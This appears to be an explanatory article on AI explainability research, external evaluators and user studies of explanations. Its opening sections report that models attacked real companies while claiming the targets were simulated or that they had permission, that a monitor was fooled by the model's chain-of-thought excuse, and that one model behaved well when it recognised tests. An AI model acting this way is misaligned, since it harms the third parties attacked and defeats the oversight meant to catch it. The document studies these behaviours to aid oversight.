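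The activation results are weaker. Besides the autoencoder, Anthropic used a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Activations associated with words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched sample. The 19% figure has no such comparison, so it is hard to know how often the autoencoder would produce "this is real" by mistake.

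The autoencoder also described 4% of 2,430 follow-up answers as rationalisations. But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing in those answers, so the descriptions may just have summarised the text. Anthropic calls the activation results inconclusive on their own. Its researchers had full access to the model, but they put the most trust in the chain of thought and follow-up answers, which they have the most experience interpreting.

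An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It described the company as real in 89% of follow-up answers, but also claimed in 75% that it had permission. Evidence that the company was real didn't change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut its rate of action against the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The explanation for Mythos 5 therefore doesn't fit Opus 4.7, although the same company built both. Explanations of Qwen's behaviour may likewise not apply to Claude. However, in all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, reminders lost their effect after a few more turns.

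The third incident shows why one transcript can be misleading. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When investigators reran it from that point, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so an explanation of why it stopped would have described a rare outcome.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in training, using a method available only to a developer. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more exercises in respecting limits. One such exercise gives the model an impossible task and rewards it only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where high scores mean severely biased reasoning, the retrained version had a median of 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

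Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. The experiment identifies one contributing factor, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

The investigation also showed that a monitor can work less well when it reads a model's chain of thought. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw the model's reasoning and about 50% when it didn't. The reasoning mentioned a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. By contrast, Baker and colleagues had found that seeing the reasoning helped monitors on coding tasks. Reasoning that reveals what the model is doing helps a monitor, but reasoning that contains a convincing excuse can make the monitor less effective.

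Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account. They relied heavily on language models to classify the results and couldn't check every label by hand. They haven't examined the fourth incident in the same depth as the others. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the text, but they can't check the activation results without access to the model.

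### Assessors inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed to investigate the same incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic ran for an initial eight weeks and covered additional transcripts and confidential conversations with staff. Outside testers used to get much less access. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those tests covered what a model could do before release, not how the company trained and used it.

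Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the final version of a model, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

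Companies had already taken some steps towards this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced what the company calls employee-like access for a METR team. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

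OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The details come from two assessors' accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from statements by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

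| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff | Its own reports. Anthropic can't block them but can require redactions in set categories. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
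| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, over six weeks | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using samples from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Only Goodfire's project is mainly about a model's internals. The other assessors will mostly study behaviour, written reasoning, training and safeguards, so the new access will probably produce more evidence about how closed models behave than about how they work internally. Goodfire could check whether its findings about neurons in open models also hold for OpenAI's models,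 but it hasn't said it will publish such a comparison.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refuses.

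Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot breaks Altman's pledge. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Goodfire's independence is also complicated because OpenAI explored buying it and Anthropic backs it.

Neither company's announcement names a university among its assessors. Little has changed for academics who want to patch activations in leading closed models. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace public research and that it will support efforts to widen access for other researchers.

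### Who decides what the public learns

Companies give two main reasons for keeping information private. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors, while other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, since someone with a model's weights could train away its safeguards and a competitor could copy a training method. But secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies.

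The agreements let assessors talk about what they had to leave out. METR's team at Anthropic can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Сизов reports that the set categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Redacting the architecture matters for explainability because outsiders need to know it to judge whether a finding from an open model might transfer.

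Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report.

These rules are improvised, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Funding is also unsettled. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, while Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

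An early test of the arrangement at Anthropic came in November, when METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, and METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

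A committee of the British parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the missing material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

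## Who needs explanations and whether they help

Outside assessors want to know whether a company's models are safe, but most people who need an explanation have a narrower question, such as why a program keeps making the same error or why a lender turned them down.

### Five people with different questions

A developer may find that her customer-service chatbot keeps quoting a 14-day refund period when the company allows 30 days. To fix the error, she needs to find its source. Input attribution can show whether the chatbot took the figure from an outdated document in its prompt. If no document contains the figure, it probably came from training, and she would need the model's weights to look further. Unlike most people who receive explanations, she can test one by acting on it. If she deletes the document and the error disappears, the explanation was good enough for her purpose.

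A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to follow it for one patient. She needs reasons she can check against the patient's scan and history, and some sign of when the model is likely to be wrong. An account of the model's activations would hardly help her. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who usually insist on faithfulness, accept that it may be unnecessary when someone only wants to decide whether to rely on an output.

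A bank's risk team has to know how a model behaves across thousands of loan applications. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. The team could change one detail, such as the applicant's sex, in many applications and average the effect on the model's recommendations. If the bank runs an open-weight model, the team could also train probes to flag problems as the model works.

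A regulator who supervises many banks needs a test that works on all their models. Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to prefer methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, such as a fixed set of test cases. Sometimes a regulator may not need to know the cause of each decision. For example, it can find out whether a model is equally accurate for two groups of people by measuring the model's accuracy for each group.

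An applicant whom a bank turns down for a loan wants to know why, and what she could correct, change or challenge. A counterfactual answers this most directly: "With an income of €3,000 a month instead of €2,500, you would have got the loan." Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual about age or race can be faithful without giving the applicant anything she can change. It might still give her grounds for a complaint.

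### What different fields use

Calderon and Reichart looked for such differences by comparing papers in NLP with papers in other fields. They assume that most people in NLP develop models and most people elsewhere only use them. Explanations of internal components were about five times as common in NLP. Fields also differed in whether they explained single cases or general behaviour:

| Field | Single cases | General behaviour |
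|---|---|---|
| NLP and computer science | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Health, including psychology | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| Neuroscience | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Social sciences, including economics and education | 57.7% | 42.3% |

Health research favours explanations of single cases, as a doctor's needs would suggest. Probing accounts for 64% of neuroscience papers, which typically use it to relate a model's activations to brain activity. Calderon and Reichart write that social scientists, like neuroscientists, prefer general explanations, but their figures show that most social science papers explain single cases, almost the same share as in NLP. The labels for whether an explanation is general or about a single case were the least reliable in their study, so only the neuroscience result is clearly different from the rest.

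Some scientists can use an explanation that shows only a correlation. For example, one group interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a possible risk factor for suicidal thoughts, a hypothesis that others can test in a controlled study.

Outside NLP, 48.7% of the 2023 and 2024 papers that used a large language model relied on natural-language explanations, compared with 6.2% of those that didn't use one. The published percentages imply that the first group contained only about 115 papers, so 48.7% is roughly 56 papers. LIME and SHAP were less common in papers that used a large language model (4.3%) than in the others (17.5%).

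Calderon and Reichart give two reasons for the differences between NLP and other fields. People outside NLP care less about a model's internals, and they tend to choose methods with convenient software. The second reason makes the first hard to establish, because a hospital researcher who asks GPT-4 for its reasons may prefer an explanation in words or may have no way to see the model's activations. Counting papers also leaves out most of the people who need explanations, such as patients and loan applicants, because they rarely write papers.

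### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods and asked each to describe a recent project. The survey covered explainability in general, not only for language models.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used input attribution | 24 | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
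| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 29.4% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Had difficulty explaining the results to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Had difficulty fitting explanations into their workflow | 13 | 38.2% |
| Found explanations at least moderately helpful | 26 | 76.5% |

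At least seven participants must have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality, since the two groups, of 26 and 15, add up to seven more than the number of participants. They may have been right, for instance if an explanation led them to a bug they could then confirm. But Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

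The sample of 34 people is so small that, even if it were random, the true share who find explanations helpful could be anywhere from about 60% to 88%. It probably wasn't representative, because people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

Specialists in language technology were less positive when interviewed. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. Ten worked in industry and five at universities. All 15 used methods such as SHAP or LIME, but 11 said their methods weren't sufficient for their goals. This doesn't contradict the survey, because a method can be helpful and still fall short of what a project needs. Like the survey, the interviews are weakened by low participation, since only about one in six of the people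 contacted took part.

Interviewees also said that their usual methods are infeasible for models as large as those behind ChatGPT, and that good explanations are harder to get for languages other than English. Several wanted software for explaining generated text, because existing tools mostly cover a fixed set of classification tasks.

The industry examples in these interviews reflect that limit. A data scientist described projects in which explanations helped show why a model was accepting or rejecting a claim. An AI model steward at a large Canadian financial-services company used decision trees to classify text because people can follow how a tree reaches its result. A company can use a readable model to sort insurance claims, but not to run a chatbot that discusses the claims with customers. Some companies monitor generated text with internal methods, such as the safety filters Goodfire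 describes, but neither the survey nor the interviews measured how common this is.

### When explanations increase misplaced trust

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor test. A useful explanation should make them more likely to follow a model's good advice and less likely to follow its bad advice. If it makes them follow all advice more often, it will improve their decisions only when the model is usually right.

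*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but didn't claim to describe how the model had reached it.

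| Shown with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time, so the benefit might be larger if they did so more often. However, the researchers had found that the sources were real and relevant, which users of ordinary chatbots can't assume.

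People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered correctly without help. A wrong answer therefore often matched what people already believed. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction.

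In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found no gain in accuracy from explanations. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

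Explanations had no detectable effect on people's accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the model's prediction (p = 0.03). The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in reliance. The neutral explanation increased reliance most clearly, while the extremely persuasive one seems to have put some people off. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a fairly accurate model more often didn't make people more accurate.

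### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided explanations persuade people too easily, an obvious remedy is to also show them the case against the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared this format with others in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High-school graduates judged answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, all from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each format had 25 participants.

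| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

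The table doesn't support the abstract's strong claim that only the two-sided format genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments on both sides. Each figure for wrong answers also comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% has a margin of error of around 14 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

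The last column gives clearer evidence. People most often found the argument for the answer helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument afterwards. They rated the actual chain of thought lowest, although it came from the model that produced the answer. A chain of thought isn't always faithful, but the ratings are still a good example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

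### Letting people check the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two documents used as evidence, which participants could open with a click. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

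The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people used the verdict (p = 0.164). When the verdict was wrong, they used it 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. People could also choose "do more research" without penalty, unlike in most real decisions.

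Explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Some participants said the explanations were useful summaries of the evidence, and others used them to find errors in the AI's reasoning. Relying on a summary saves time, but readers can miss a document that contradicts the verdict if the summary leaves it out.

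Warren and colleagues' participants opened the evidence far more often than Kim and colleagues' participants followed links. One likely reason is that the documents were in the same window. Companies could therefore reduce misplaced reliance by showing the relevant passage next to an answer instead of linking to it. Even then, people need to know where a passage comes from. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy.

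### Doctors and expert judgement

Even experts make mistakes when they rely on bad advice. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment shows how much error explanations would have to correct but doesn't test whether they could correct it.

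*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4's explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

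Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 19.2. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone, although the interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

Some of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. But when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect from the reasoning. That comparison used fewer cases and excluded some where the format might have mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

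Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to find and correct errors, but their data on wrong diagnoses give little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the flawed reasoning behind it. Those who saw a diagnosis with only a brief text followed wrong ones 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did worst, following a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. Offering alternatives therefore doesn't necessarily make people more critical, at least when the model ranks them by probability and gives no arguments against its first choice.

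A user's experience may matter more than the format of the explanation. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased outputs greatly reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought didn't restore it. Less experienced physicians, who gain most from a model, may also be least able to tell when its explanation is wrong.

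All five experiments that varied the explanation used text written by a language model. None gave people attribution scores, circuits or descriptions of neurons. Only Palod and colleagues compared a model's own chain of thought with an argument by another model. The results are therefore evidence about the explanations chatbot users normally see, and do not show whether more faithful explanations would improve people's decisions.

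### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such automated decisions.

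The court held that the person must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how it used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the person may see.

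Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, when a decision significantly affects someone. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses. Such a delay could leave the right with little practical effect until those rules apply.

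Neither duty requires a company to find circuits or interpret neurons. To explain the system's role, the company mainly has to describe the procedure, such as who read the model's recommendation and whether that person could overrule it. Counterfactual tests can supply much of the rest, even for a closed model. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications. The lender could run one application 100 times with the applicant's real income of €2,500 a month and 100 times with €3,000. If the model recommends rejection 80 times at the real income and 20 times at the higher one, the lender can truthfully say that income made a large difference.

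In the same test, the model recommended approval in 20 of the 100 runs with the applicant's real income, so the rejection was partly a matter of chance, an issue that older scoring systems did not raise. To explain the decision honestly, the lender would have to disclose this. The lender also needs to keep access to the version of the model it used, because a newer one may respond differently.

Asking the model why it recommended rejection and sending the applicant its reply would be easier for the lender but risky under either law, because a model's account of its own reasons can leave out what actually changed its answer. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to work out what the AI Act required, and wanted precise specifications they could test their methods against. Only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey named regulatory compliance as a goal of their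 explanations.

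## Competing proposals for a broader research agenda

Researchers who think explainability research should change direction disagree about where it should go. Some want to set clear goals before developing more methods, while others would start from the most pressing safety problem. Others propose studying users instead of model internals, having language models do more of the explaining, or training models to be easier to understand.

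One example can illustrate all of these proposals. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient that she can take ibuprofen every day for back pain, although she mentioned twelve messages earlier that she has chronic kidney disease. Doctors generally advise people with that condition against ibuprofen. The clinic wants to prevent such errors, the patient needs to notice this one before she acts on it, and a researcher may want to know why the model's answer didn't take the disease into account.

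### Defining the goal first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. The 34 people they surveyed had used 40 different methods, including 16 kinds of input attribution. Without an agreed goal, nobody can say which explanation is right when two methods contradict each other.

They divide the missing groundwork into four problems, the first of which is a lack of clear definitions. For example, researchers have no standard definition of a "concept", and many methods have settings with no clear meaning, such as how few features an autoencoder should use.

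The second is the properties an explanation needs besides faithfulness. One of these is completeness, which depends on the task. A heat map might correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram, but if the radiologist had already found the lesion, she learns nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next.

The third is evaluation. Automated scores can be precise but irrelevant to anyone's work, so the paper proposes checking each score against a real task. For the clinic, researchers could give developers four kinds of explanation and record how often each helps them find the cause of the ibuprofen error. If the explanations with the best faithfulness scores also lead to the most repairs, later studies of debugging could rely on the score, though it might still be useless in a study of patients.

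The last problem is that people differ in what they can do with an explanation. A developer can change the chatbot's instructions or retrain the model, while a pharmacist might only be allowed to add a rule about kidney patients. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify what each person can change and how that change reaches the system.

Their checklist for papers has five items. The examples here apply them to the ibuprofen error:

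| Item | A paper that meets it | A paper that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Looks for the smallest change to the conversation that makes the chatbot warn about ibuprofen | Looks for "medical concepts" without defining a concept |
| Falsifiable claims | Predicts which new conversations will go wrong | Makes a claim that no experiment could contradict |
| Faithfulness | Changes the supposed cause and measures the effect on the advice | Treats a sensible-looking picture as proof |
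| Application | Helps a developer choose a repair | Says only that the method "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | Tests whether developers find the cause more often with the explanation | Reports only automated scores |

They cite existing work that meets each of the five, but don't expect one paper to meet them all. They also want reviewers to accept a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Otherwise, a researcher who follows the checklist may find it harder to publish than one who proposes another method.

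Deep learning counts against this view, since engineers found methods that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress because predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks. They say explainability has no such signal, so they expect more methods to add to the confusion. This seems right for explanations meant for users, since experiments with users have had mixed results. It is less true of finding circuits, where researchers can now test methods on models whose circuits are already known. But researchers had to build those tests first, which is the kind of groundwork the paper calls for.

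Another worry is that models change quickly, so a rough method that helps someone today may be worth more than a framework that arrives in five years. The paper responds that neglecting principles wastes effort on dead ends. Its proposal is more moderate than it first sounds, because researchers could keep developing methods, and research aimed mainly at understanding how models work is exempt. However, its surveys document the problem but don't test the remedy, which could be done by checking whether practitioners get more use out of papers that meet the checklist.

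### Solving current safety problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wants researchers to choose a test before a method, but it selects tests by their importance for safety. Nanda and colleagues accept a proxy task if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to their real goal. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and developing a new method only if these fail.

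Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of the company's existing tests, but mainly because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. This partly repaired the tests without a full account of the model's circuits.

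The DeepMind team is more critical of its own research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

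A year later, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

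Lindsey first argues that the research is needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic expects to catch fewer problems by reading what the model writes. Incidents such as the attacks on real companies have also created a need for investigations. Nanda and colleagues also cite rapid progress in AI and the record of their own field, where near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They think the strongest argument for their new approach is that it seems likely to have an impact.

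It is uncertain whether tools for reading activations are ready for this work. In Anthropic's investigation of the attacks, the strongest evidence came from editing the transcript and rerunning the model, while the activation results were inconclusive. A team that strictly followed the DeepMind advice might often not use interpretability.

The ibuprofen error could easily follow that pattern. Suppose the clinic's developers write 500 test conversations in which a patient's condition makes a common drug unsafe, and the chatbot gets 60 wrong. They add an instruction to check the whole conversation for medical conditions before recommending a drug, and the number of errors falls to 10. The project has succeeded, although nobody knows why the model made the error or whether it will return in the next version.

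### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer

Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will produce repairs like this one and little understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that studying a model's internals takes extra effort, yet researchers who do it have to compete on the same measures as people who only edit prompts. As a result, work survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The essay advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

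One commenter on the DeepMind post objects more broadly that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans expected to work within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can substantially reduce AI risks should generally prefer it.

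Nanda and colleagues support some research driven by curiosity. They recommend setting a time limit on exploratory projects, starting in a setting where researchers are likely to learn something useful, and using a proxy task at the end to check that the finding matters. They don't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and they say it should continue.

This would accommodate many exploratory projects, but perhaps not the most original. Researchers found induction heads in very small models that posed no safety problem, and they might have struggled to name a proxy task for them. On the other hand, the team's experience with autoencoders shows that a group can spend a long time pursuing an attractive measure without learning much. A sensible compromise would be to ask ambitious projects for predictions instead of immediate uses. For example, researchers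 who propose a mechanism for the ibuprofen error should be able to use it to predict whether the chatbot will make the same mistake with naproxen, a related painkiller, or when the patient mentions her disease in the last message instead of the first.

The balance between the two approaches matters more now that both companies have moved in the same direction. If they do less long-term work, more of it will depend on startups and on universities, which mostly have to use open models.

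### Explaining the system around the model

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, question whether explaining a model's internals is a useful goal for most people. They begin with ChatGPT's summary of one of their papers. ChatGPT made up the paper's authors and publication details and added a third dimension to a framework that had two. The last error was so plausible that one of the paper's authors almost missed it.

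They then ask how a school pupil who uses ChatGPT for homework would benefit from knowing what activates neuron 2142. The pupil can't inspect the neuron or do anything with the answer. They judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what its reader can do with it, such as change a request, challenge a decision or learn when not to rely on the system. Since people and AI do the work together, an explanation can also cover the people.

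Ehsan and Riedl describe three ways to do this without examining the model's internals. The first, social transparency, shows who did what with the system's earlier recommendations, when and why. In their example, an AI tool suggests a price to a salesman and lists the factors behind it. He offers that price and loses the client. He might have chosen differently had he known that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, or that a director had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. They cite a study of people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, in which such information helped users judge how much to trust the system.

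The second is to question the model from outside. A program splits the user's question into smaller ones that are easier to check. The patient's chatbot might say that ibuprofen is fine for her, but also answer "yes" when the program asks whether ibuprofen can harm damaged kidneys. She can see that the two answers conflict without understanding the model.

The third is to show people where the system's design doesn't fit their situation. Ehsan and Riedl call these mismatches seams and compare the approach to a map of the places in a house where the Wi-Fi doesn't work. For the clinic, a seam might be that the chatbot can't open the patient's medical record. With a notice saying "I can't see your test results", she would know to check with someone who can.

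These explanations leave out why the model failed. The clinic's developers could show every patient the notice and still not know why the chatbot disregarded a disease the patient had mentioned. Social transparency also needs colleagues who face similar decisions. Someone asking a chatbot for advice at home doesn't have them, and colleagues can all make the same mistake. Ehsan and Riedl could reply that the patient needs to avoid the ibuprofen, not repair the model, which is a strong answer for her but doesn't help the developer.

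Part of their case has weakened since 2024. They argued that a model's internal values mean little to most people unless someone turns them into a readable summary, and researchers now have tools that attempt this. But most users still can't access the activations of the chatbots they use, and the summaries may be wrong.

### Language models as explainers

Singh and colleagues see language models as a way to make explanations more ambitious. They name two priorities: developing explanations that users can question, and using language models to find patterns in datasets, including those unrelated to AI.

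The second idea may be more useful for the clinic. The developers could use another model to analyze 10,000 of the chatbot's conversations and generate a hypothesis, such as that the chatbot tends to give unsafe advice when a patient mentioned her condition more than ten messages earlier. They can test this by moving the remark closer to her question in new conversations. If the advice improves, they have good evidence about the cause, regardless of how the model produced the hypothesis.

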